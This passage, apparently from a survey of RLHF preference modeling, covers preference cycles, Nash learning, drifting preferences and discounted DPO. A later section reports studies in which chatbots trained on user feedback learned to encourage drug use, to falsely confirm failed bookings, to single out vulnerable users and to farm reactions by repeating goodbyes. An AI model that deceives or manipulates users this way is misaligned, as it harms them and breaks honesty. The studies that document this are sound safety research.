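The hybrid learned faster in an artificial test with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. Accuracy first rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognize the fourth response, which appears in half of the six pairs, then climbed toward 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage sooner than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. A two-dimensional General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle.

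### Training as a game

A policy cannot maximize a score that doesn't exist. In a cycle, every response loses to some other response, so developers need a different definition of the best policy. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, takes it from game theory. As Liu and colleagues describe it, two policies answer the same prompt, and each tries to produce the response that annotators would prefer. The method looks for the policy π that solves

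max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′),

where P(π beats π′) is the probability that an annotator prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. Practical versions also include a KL penalty for each policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time.

In the voting cycle, a policy that always gives A fails this test because an opponent that always gives C beats it two-thirds of the time. Policies that always give B or always give C fail in the same way. But a policy that gives each response a third of the time cannot lose on average. Against an opponent that always gives A, it ties when it gives A, wins one-third of the time when it gives B and two-thirds when it gives C, which averages to one-half. By symmetry, the result is the same against opponents that always give B or always give C.

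Liu and colleagues prove that, apart from exact ties, the equilibrium policy mixes responses only when no response beats all the others by majority vote. If one response does, the policy always gives it, even if the rest form a cycle. In the example with log-odds of 1, 1 and 5, the policy always gives A, so this method corrects Bradley-Terry's reversed ranking.

Self-play methods approach the equilibrium by having the policy compete against itself. In self-play preference optimization, or SPPO, the policy writes several responses to each prompt and a preference model compares them. Each round then updates the policy according to

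new π(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π)),

where P(y beats π) is the average win rate of response y against the policy's own responses and η sets the size of the step. Responses that beat what the policy usually writes become more common.

In a cycle, the response that this update favors keeps changing. If the policy starts with 60% A, 20% B and 20% C, then C has the best win rate, at 57%, because it beats the common response A. As C becomes more common, B starts to win more often, and then A does. Huang and colleagues' convergence proof applies to the average of the policies from all the rounds, not to the last one, but their experiments evaluate the policy from a single round, after at most three rounds.

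The difference between the game-theoretic solution and ordinary RLHF depends on how strong the cycles are. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, analyze a simple algorithm for Nash learning and find that its first step is ordinary RLHF, where the reward for each response is its average preference score against the reference model's responses. Later steps differ from the first only because of the part of the preferences that scores cannot reproduce. If that part is small, the game-theoretic solution is close to ordinary RLHF, and most of the difference between them appears by the second step.

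In NVIDIA's current pairwise method, the reward for a response already depends on what else the policy is writing at that stage of training. If NVIDIA combines the verdicts into something close to an average win rate, the method resembles self-play.

### Do the new models help?

Zhang and colleagues reported that their General Preference Model beat Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, which tests whether a preference model picks the better of two responses. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma base model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But when Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of model themselves, the small Bradley-Terry model reached 79.8% and the best General Preference Model 81.0%, so most of the original gain seems to have come from a weak baseline.

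On RewardBench 2, a harder successor that mostly asks for the best of four responses, the differences are smaller still:

| Preference model | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Best General Preference Model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Best Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The hybrid leads in both columns, but only by about a point. Removing parts of its design changes the results by similar amounts, and not always for the worse. A larger version of the 8-billion-parameter hybrid scored 70.7% with all its parts and 71.3% without the rule that vectors must have length 1. These benchmarks also mark certain responses as correct, so a model that gives each response a single score could solve them if its scores were accurate. Better results on them show that the extra numbers help a model learn, but provide little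 evidence about how it handles cycles.

How the General Preference Model compares with Bradley-Terry for training policies depends heavily on whether the win rate is corrected for response length. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with two self-play methods and two sizes of preference model, and tested it after each of three rounds. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of prompts. In all 12 comparisons, the General Preference Model led to a higher win rate than Bradley-Terry, by 0.7 to 4.9 points, but also to longer responses. With the win rate corrected for length, it did worse than Bradley-Terry in 10 of the 12. In the most extreme case, responses averaged 3,249 tokens, against 1,969 with Bradley-Terry.

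Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment and used the length-corrected win rate for AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard, the other benchmark in the table, uses difficult prompts. The results after three rounds are:

| Preference model and training method | AlpacaEval, 2B preference model | Arena-Hard, 2B preference model | AlpacaEval, 8B preference model | Arena-Hard, 8B preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
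| Before training | 33.1% | 29.9% | 33.1% | 29.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.1% | 40.9% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| General Preference Model, SPPO | 40.3% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 41.2% |
| Hybrid, SPPO | 43.0% | 43.6% | 40.6% | 44.6% |
| Hybrid, scheduled training | 44.8% | 46.8% | 41.9% | 44.7% |

The hybrid clearly outperforms Bradley-Terry with the small preference model. With the larger one, the two tie on AlpacaEval and the hybrid leads by a point on Arena-Hard, which suggests that a stronger base model makes up for much of what a single score loses. Language models judged all of these responses. In a check on 500 pairs, one human evaluator agreed with the AlpacaEval judge 88% of the time.

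Scheduled training, in the last row of the table, has the best results in all four columns. It multiplies the score part of the hybrid by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, where t is the round number. The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first round, 29% of its normal weight in the second and 42% in the third. When Huang and colleagues reversed the schedule, starting with only the cyclic part, the AlpacaEval result with the larger preference model fell from 41.9% to 38.7%. They see this as evidence for teaching general quality before finer points. It is at least as consistent with the cyclic part contributing little, since the best policy came from a schedule that kept that part below half its normal weight throughout.

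Real votes support the new models even less. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a General Preference Model, which can represent cycles, to Arena data. It used four parameters for each language model and gained almost nothing over plain Bradley-Terry. There was more to learn from those votes, but the ability to represent cycles did not help to find it. On a random sample of held-out votes from the larger dataset, a correction with only six parameters, based on which language models are related, gained about five times as much as any of the flexible models, mostly by predicting ties better.

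This is strong evidence about leaderboards but weaker evidence about reward models, because cycles that run in different directions on different prompts could cancel out across the Arena's votes. A better test would have many people compare every pair among several responses to the same prompt, then check which kind of model best predicts other people's votes on those pairs. Until someone runs that test, the case for replacing Bradley-Terry rests mainly on experiments with small models and artificial cycles.

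### Would a user want a mixed answer?

Liu and colleagues regard mixing as an advantage of Nash learning. When users ask for opinions, a policy that always gives the same response hides the views of everyone who disagrees with it. Variety also helps when they ask for story ideas or gift suggestions. But the equilibrium protects minority views only when no response beats all the others. If 51% of annotators prefer A to every alternative, the policy always gives A, however strongly the other 49% object. Mixing is harmful when a cycle comes from confusion. If an LLM judge contradicts itself about which of three cities is largest, a policy trained against it should not pick one of them at random.

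The proportions in the mixture can be odd as well. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A:

| Response | Average win rate against the other two | Share of the equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 17% |
| B | 35% | 17% |
| C | 50% | 67% |

A is the most popular response on average, and a Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons would rank it first. The equilibrium policy gives C two-thirds of the time, because only B beats C, and B loses badly to A. That makes sense against an opponent who studies the policy and exploits its weaknesses, but a chatbot's users don't do this. Koriyama and Liang make the same objection more generally. They call the method pessimistic and question whether a worst-case objective suits the training of generative models. In their alternative, the policy repeatedly replaces its current response with a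 new one, favoring responses that people prefer to the current one. When cycles are weak, however, this gives nearly the same result as Nash learning.

The mixture may not make the average user any better off. If the policy in the voting example always gives A, Maria gets her favorite, Ines her second choice and Tom his last. Under the equilibrium, each of them gets their first, second and last choices equally often, which is fairer but gives the same average rank. If the policy had the user's identity as an input, it could give each person their favorite every time. A single score per response for each user would be enough to train it, because each person's own ranking is consistent.

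## Preferences that change and comparison data that goes stale

Giving each user a separate score works only while that user's ranking stays the same. Preference datasets can take months or years to collect, and in that time people change their minds, discover that an answer was wrong or get used to better chatbots. The Bradley-Terry loss does not depend on when they gave their labels.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B until a certain date, and only 30% do afterward. If the developer collected equal numbers of labels before and after that date, half of the pooled labels favor A and the best-fitting score gap is zero. The model predicts indifference, although the population was never evenly split. Without dates, the developer can't distinguish these labels from those of a population that was always evenly split.

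In general, the fitted share for a pair is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …,

where p₁ is the share who preferred A in the first period and w₁ is the fraction of the labels that the developer collected then. If three-quarters of the labels predate the change, the pooled share is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%, a score gap of 0.41 in A's favor. A policy that starts with equal probabilities and trains with β = 0.1 would then give A 98% of the time, when 70% of people now prefer B. Collecting more labels in the same proportions only makes the average more precise. The KL penalty doesn't help either, because it restrains the policy without updating the scores.

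Pooling labels from different years can even create a preference cycle. Suppose everyone ranks three responses A > B > C in the first year, B > C > A in the second and C > A > B in the third. With equal numbers of labels from each year, two-thirds favor A over B, B over C and C over A, as in the example of Maria, Tom and Ines. A preference model that can represent cycles would fit these labels perfectly and learn a cycle, even though nobody had cyclic preferences in any year.

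### Asking the same people again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how stable people's choices are by repeating the same moral dilemmas over several days. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each comparison described the patients by eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, dependents and past violent crimes. The researchers invited people to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

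Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order each time so that participants would not recognize them. In two easy ones, seven of the eight features favored the same patient. In another two, two features favored each patient and the rest were equal, and in the last two the features split four against four. The researchers measured how often participants departed from their own most frequent answer to each comparison. The average was between 6% and 20%, depending on the comparison, and was lowest for the two easy ones. Someone who flipped a coin every time would average only 34% to 38%, because the measure counts only the less frequent answer.

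People were less consistent when a choice was close according to their own fitted preferences, and when they took many features into account. Keswani and colleagues see this as evidence that the reversals are more than random noise. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts the first pattern from noise alone, since a smaller score gap brings the probability of choosing either option closer to 50%.

Taken together, each person's choices give better evidence of real change. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which would not happen if preferences and error rates had stayed the same. The effect was weak, however, with a correlation of −0.12.

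Unstable participants were also harder to predict. The researchers split the group at the median on each measure, which put 147 people in the stable half on both and 153 in the unstable half on both. A Bradley-Terry model trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The difference was 5 points for a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices together, but this model did worse than the individual ones for all groups. Some of the difference is unavoidable, since no model can predict choices made at random. But for the unstable group, models trained on one session also tended to make more errors as time went on, a trend that was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training.

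### Considered change, simplified reasoning and noise

People may change an answer because they have thought again, because they have started to use a simpler rule, or because they made a mistake. These reasons call for different treatment of old labels. In the kidney task they might look like this:

| Reason for the change | Example | Labels to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Considered change | A participant decides that past crimes should not matter | The later ones |
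| Simplified reasoning | A participant ends up looking only at years of life gained | The later ones if this reflects a settled view, the earlier ones if it reflects fatigue |
| Noise | A participant overlooks the waiting time | All of them equally |

In the study, participants with stable answers did rely on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. The least stable group kept using many features and weighted them differently from session to session. Their preferences may still have been forming, in which case Keswani and colleagues suggest collecting more choices before training on them. But estimates of eight weights from 60 noisy choices would shift even if the underlying preferences were fixed. The researchers conclude that developers cannot answer such questions from choices alone and also need to ask people for their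 reasons.

Asking people the same question again can at least separate noise from lasting change. If someone gives two different answers within the same session, the cause is almost certainly noise. If answers differ more often after a month or a year than within a session, the difference is an estimate of real change. Noise also tends to leave the overall share of people choosing A unchanged between rounds, because switches from A to B offset switches from B to A. A reward model that pools many people's choices can therefore learn as much from an old noisy label as from a new one.

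### From kidney patients to chatbot answers

Findings about how much preferences change seem to apply to chatbots better than findings about why they change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions, then did so again three days later. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about the user. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases, rising to 74% when the original preference was strong and falling to 59% when it was slight.

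This is about what we would expect from the hardest kidney comparisons. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is also 68%. But the sample is small, and some of the mismatches may be second verdicts of "about the same" rather than reversals.

The causes probably differ because a chatbot's answer often contains claims that people can check, whereas the kidney dilemmas have no agreed solution. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations and to rate them again after a related email arrived. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. One participant had confidently repeated ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues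 before learning that the policy had been repealed.

In a case like this, the first rating was wrong from the start, so giving it less weight as it ages would be a poor remedy. Asking for ratings after people have used the answer would be better. It is unclear how often this matters, because most of the conversations were about homework and trust was the only one of five qualities with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045).

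### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

These studies lasted days or weeks, but Chatbot Arena collected votes on the same language models for more than a year. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. Voters can choose one of the two answers, call a tie or mark both as bad.

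For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Controlling for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the conversations reduced the estimate only to 1.57. The share also rose among repeated votes from the same network address, a proxy for the same person, and newcomers who arrived later were harsher. Chen and colleagues think that better models raised people's expectations. If so, AI systems mildly changed the preferences by which people judge them, but other gradual influences could also explain the rise.

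Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. The 95% interval for its total change over those seven months extends at most 1.9 points in either direction, while "both are bad" gained about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in 2023, but the Arena had few votes and models then.

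A Bradley-Terry reward model's predictions depend only on score differences, so they don't change if people's standards rise equally for all responses. Absolute labels are more vulnerable to rising standards, because a person may give a thumbs-down in 2024 to an answer they would have accepted in 2023.

Chen and colleagues also found a way to correct absolute labels. For each model, they estimated each month's change from votes on other unchanged models and subtracted it from that model's votes. Across 18 models, this reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

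The steady choices are weaker evidence about individual responses, because the figure averages over many prompts and pairs of models. Voters could have come to prefer shorter answers without changing the figure, as long as the stronger model's answers were not usually shorter or longer than the weaker model's.

### Giving old labels less weight

If preferences between responses do change, the simplest repair is to make old labels count for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this in a version of DPO that they call Non-Stationary DPO:

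loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(gap).

The gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, both of which DPO infers from the policy. T is the present time step, t is the step when the annotator chose, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Labels from the latest step have full weight, and each step further back multiplies the weight by γ. A sliding window is a cruder alternative that gives full weight to recent labels and none to older ones.

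With weekly steps and γ = 0.95, a label that is a year older than the newest ones has a weight of 0.95⁵², or about 0.07. It takes 14 such labels to count as much as one new one. To see the effect on the earlier example, suppose that a developer has collected the same number of labels every week for two years, and that the share preferring A fell from 70% to 30% half a year ago:

| Method | Weight on labels from after the change | Predicted share choosing A | Random error if nothing had changed |
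|---|---|---|---|
| All labels equally | 25% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Last 52 weeks only | 50% | 50% | 1.4 |
| Weekly discount of 0.95 | 74% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Last 26 weeks only | 100% | 30% | 2.0 |

The last column shows the drawback of each method compared with using every label equally. If preferences had stayed the same, all four methods would be right on average, but those that use less of the data would have larger random errors. The discount leaves the developer with as much information as 39 of the 104 weeks would provide if weighted equally. The 26-week window gives the correct current share only because it happens to start when preferences changed, a date developers seldom know.

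Son and colleagues prove a limit on the regret of their method, meaning how much less reward the trained policy earns under current preferences than the best policy would. The proof assumes that:

- annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model at each moment;
- the policy only adjusts weights on a fixed set of features, which have limited size, and the best weights are unique;
- the reference model's responses vary in all of these features;
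- the number of labels in each time step stays between fixed limits;
- the total change in the best weights is at most a known number B.

With a suitable γ, the regret is then at most of the order of

d · √B · n^(−1/4),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n the number of labels. When preferences are fixed, standard methods achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many labels instead of 4 times as many. Because each step has a limited number of labels, collecting more of them also takes longer. If preferences drift at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n, and the bound gets worse as the data accumulate. The recommended discount, γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), also depends on B, which a developer would have to guess.

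Son and colleagues simulated all of the drift in their experiments. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on labels spread over 100 time steps, usually with γ = 0.95. In one dataset, the labels gradually shifted from survey answers given in the United States to those given in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted version predicted more than 60% of current preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In other datasets, the labels switched abruptly from one reward model's preferences to another's. The discounted version's advantage reached about 20 percentage points when the switch was recent and reversed nearly all the labels, a far more drastic change than any in the Arena votes. For one dataset, the researchers also calculated γ from the time of the switch, which a real developer probably wouldn't know.

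Sliding windows were more sensitive to their settings than discounting was. In a small artificial test, a window that matched the final stable period did about as well, but longer windows did worse because they included conflicting labels. Discounting worked well for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

When preferences stayed the same, the discounted version matched ordinary DPO, so down-weighting older data did no visible harm with 10,000 training pairs. Discounting could do more harm on rare subjects. If a developer last collected medical comparisons a year ago, a weekly discount of 0.95 nearly removes them, even if the medical facts are the same. A single discount also down-weights old comparisons about emojis and arithmetic at the same rate, even if only the taste for emojis has changed. *PEARL* (2026) proposes forgetting more selectively when only some users' preferences change, though its tests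 also use simulated reversals. Another idea is to show a reward model recent choices as examples instead of retraining it, but *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that the model cannot adapt to unfamiliar preferences this way without further information such as response times.

### Collecting new labels and retraining

Developers can also keep collecting labels and retrain the reward model each time. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared responses in recent conversations, and Meta trained each new reward model on all the labels it had so far, without discounting the old ones. The table gives the share of choices that four successive models predicted correctly in each batch from late 2024:

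| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy fell by 15 points on labels from less than a month later. The new batches probably contained kinds of conversations and responses that the older models had not learned to judge, rather than evidence of rapid drift in preferences. In the last row, the December model predicted each old batch slightly better than the model that Meta had trained when that batch was new. If annotators had reversed their preferences between similar responses, a single model could hardly have fit both the old labels and the new ones, unless it could tell from the text which batch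 a response came from. Discounting the old labels would therefore probably have thrown away useful data. Nie and colleagues attribute the lack of conflict between batches to annotation guidelines that they kept almost unchanged.

A fall in accuracy on new labels is therefore poor evidence that preferences have changed. A more direct test is to have people judge the same old prompts and response pairs again. Chen and colleagues recommend a fixed set like this as a stricter reference than unchanged models, because those models still receive new prompts. If the instructions and the mix of annotators also stay the same, a lasting shift in the results is evidence that preferences have changed. With 1,000 comparisons per round, a developer could detect a shift of about 4 or 5 percentage points in, for example, how often people choose the shorter response. Lambert estimates that each human comparison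 costs a dollar or more, so a round would cost at least $1,000.

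## Systems that change the preferences they are trained to satisfy

Repeating old comparisons can show that preferences have changed, but not what changed them. The AI system itself may sometimes be the cause. A chatbot's responses can change what its users like, and if developers train the next version on those users' ratings, they reward it for satisfying the changed preferences. The rising standards on Chatbot Arena may be a harmless case, since better models seem to have made voters harder to please. Training that favors responses that make people easier to please would be more worrying.

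### How changing a person can pay

Suppose a chatbot comments on two essays by the same student, who rates each comment out of ten. The chatbot can criticize or praise. At first the student gives criticism a 6 and praise a 4. Once the chatbot has praised an essay, the student comes to expect it, and from then on gives praise a 9 and criticism a 2. The total rating for both comments depends on which standards we use:

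| Comments on the two essays | Initial standards | Standards at the time of each comment | Final standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism, criticism | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Criticism, praise | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Praise, criticism | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Praise, praise | 8 | 13 | 18 |

Training that counts only the next rating favors criticism, which gets a 6 where praise gets a 4. If training instead adds up both ratings as the student gives them, it favors praise, by 13 to 12. Early praise lowers the first rating by two points, but it changes the student in a way that more than makes up for this in the second rating, even though the student's essays may be no better. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as training tries different sequences and reinforces those with the highest totals.

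In ordinary RLHF, annotators judge single responses, and the developer trains a reward model on those judgments and then freezes it. The policy can learn to sway a reader within one response, but changing that reader's later judgments earns it no reward until the developer collects new labels. Changed judgments affect training sooner when developers train repeatedly on ratings from their own returning users. Even training that rewards each response separately could then drift toward praising users, because each round of praise would leave more users who reward praise in the next round.

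### A decision process with changing rewards

The fullest formal treatment is by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which an agent's actions change the state of the world and one fixed function assigns the rewards. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the AI takes action a in state s, the probability of what comes next is

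T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action can change both the world and the person. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). If no single policy is best under all the reward functions that the person could come to have, the word "optimal" has no clear meaning until someone decides which of them count.

In this model, a policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of their future cognitive states compared with a policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

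In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, converting him yields a higher total from the third step onward. They point out that the same numbers could describe influence that seems desirable, such as getting Bob to exercise when he hates the first week and then loves it, so the mathematics alone is not enough to distinguish manipulation from help.

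They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | The person at the time of each action | Can reward changing the person |
| Final preferences | The person at the end | Rewards it even more |
| Initial preferences | The person at the start | Locks in old preferences |
| Next step only | The current person, with no credit for later rewards | Permits influence that pays off at once |
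| Natural preferences | The person as they would have become without the AI | Rules out help in improving on that course, and can still permit influence |
| Current preferences, no influence | The current person, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Privileged preferences | A version that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Agreed-upon preferences | Every version that the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

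Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems that maximize engagement over time to the first objective. They compare standard RLHF to both the second and the fourth. It resembles the second because annotators judge a response after it may already have persuaded them.

The length of time over which a system maximizes reward affects its incentives, but no length is safe. Carroll and colleagues study a simple case with two sets of preferences, one permanent switch between them and no randomness. They prove that maximizing current ratings over a long enough period always favors making the switch if the system can earn a higher average reward afterward than it ever could before. A short period removes that incentive but creates others, such as an incentive to use clickbait. Because clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, only a system that counts later rewards would avoid it.

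Using initial preferences doesn't rule out influence either. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that maximizes his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

The agreed-upon objective, which the paper calls ParetoUD, is meant to avoid choosing between versions of a person. A policy qualifies only if every reachable version rates it at least as highly as inaction. The objective is then to find a qualifying policy that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, inaction is the only policy that qualifies.

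The criterion can also be too loose. Suppose that leaving the student's essays without comments scores zero by either standard. Criticizing twice then scores 12 by the student's original standards and 4 by the altered ones, while praising twice scores 8 and 18. Both plans beat inaction by both standards, but neither plan beats the other by both. The objective therefore allows the chatbot to alter the student even though an alternative would leave the student unchanged.

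### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Small language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a safety-trained chatbot, by making responses more probable after a thumbs-up and less probable after a thumbs-down. They then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process. The 128,000 opening prompts covered therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice on risky decisions and political questions.

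Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use when the simulated user wanted encouragement, and told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users while still advising the others appropriately. This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

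The attempted remedies were unreliable. Adding safety data had little effect on the therapy behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to go.

These experiments are now dated, and they show more about exploiting users' existing weaknesses than about changing their preferences. Only the advice task contained something like the full loop, in which the chatbot encouraged a risky choice, the user enjoyed the result and later ratings rose. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. The 2% figure shows that training can lead a chatbot to single out a small minority, but not that 2% of real people would reward such responses.

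### What real users add

Meta has since trained on real reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model that predicts whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot will put a heart on a response, which happens about once in a thousand messages. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, then compared three chatbots on live traffic, with at least a million prompts for each:

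| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained chatbot sometimes said goodbye again and again for no reason. Its tone also became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The experiment shows that training on real reactions can change a chatbot's behavior, but Han and colleagues did not measure its effect on users.

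Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied how talking to a model changes people's preferences. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one randomly assigned version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points.

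At the end of the month, however, people who had used the warmer versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100 after adjusting for their answers at the start. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. In a separate trial with 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth made no significant difference to their interest in AI companionship a month later.

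This is the best evidence that a chatbot's style can change what people want from chatbots. It also suggests that ratings of how engaging a conversation was would reward warmth less as the weeks passed, while a signal based on whether users want to come back might reward it more. Flattery may also affect what people want from one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, one of which followed people over time to look for such changes.

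Ratings from real users offer little protection against systems that change users' preferences. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude and flagged those in which the chatbot risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by scripting every message to a romantic partner. Users gave the flagged interactions a thumbs-up more often than average. The comparison is observational, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response.

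Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used it to select the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering behavior. The selected responses were about as likely to be disempowering as responses picked at random.

To show the whole loop, researchers would have to measure how a chatbot changes its users, train it on their later feedback and check whether the change grows. None of these studies did all three.

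### Changing annotators to fit the model

Developers can also deliberately influence people to choose in the way the preference model assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple driving game. Each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants compared short stretches of driving. One preference model assumes people choose the stretch that earned more points, while another, based on regret, assumes they choose the stretch with better decisions. The models predict different choices when, for example, a vehicle picks up a coin while heading away from its destination.

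The researchers tried to move participants toward one model or the other:

| Intervention | Participants per group | Shift toward counting points | Shift toward judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number for each stretch | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching it, then switching to a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
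| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slight, not significant |

The researchers replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random events, neither of two new questions significantly moved people toward its intended model, and one moved them toward the wrong model. Most of the interventions still produced labels that led to a better learned reward function. The clearest exception was teaching people to count points in the original game, which made the learned function worse.

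Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is plausible in the game, because the researchers told everyone what each event was worth and could check the learned rewards against those values. Annotators who compare chatbot responses are given no such values. If a developer taught them always to choose the longer response, a model that counted words would predict their choices perfectly without measuring quality. A better fit to the labels is therefore evidence of better labels only if there is an independent way to check them.

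Research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also suggests that people often construct preferences while answering questions about them. In a classic experiment, people liked a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. The wording of annotation guidelines inevitably influences annotators in a similar way, but developers can test several wordings and report how much the labels depend on them.

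### Which version of a person should count?

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, neither or an average. Following the earlier one respects what people wanted before the system could change them. But Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. If the assistant always follows her earlier instruction, it overrides an adult who may have reconsidered. A therapy chatbot that served only a client's initial preferences might encourage the habits of thought that led the client to seek help.

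People judging later have lived with the consequences and often know more, but successful manipulation also leaves them satisfied. Sharma and colleagues found that ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't really theirs, often because the users expressed regret. Relying on later judgments therefore catches the harms that people notice but misses the ones that have changed their minds.

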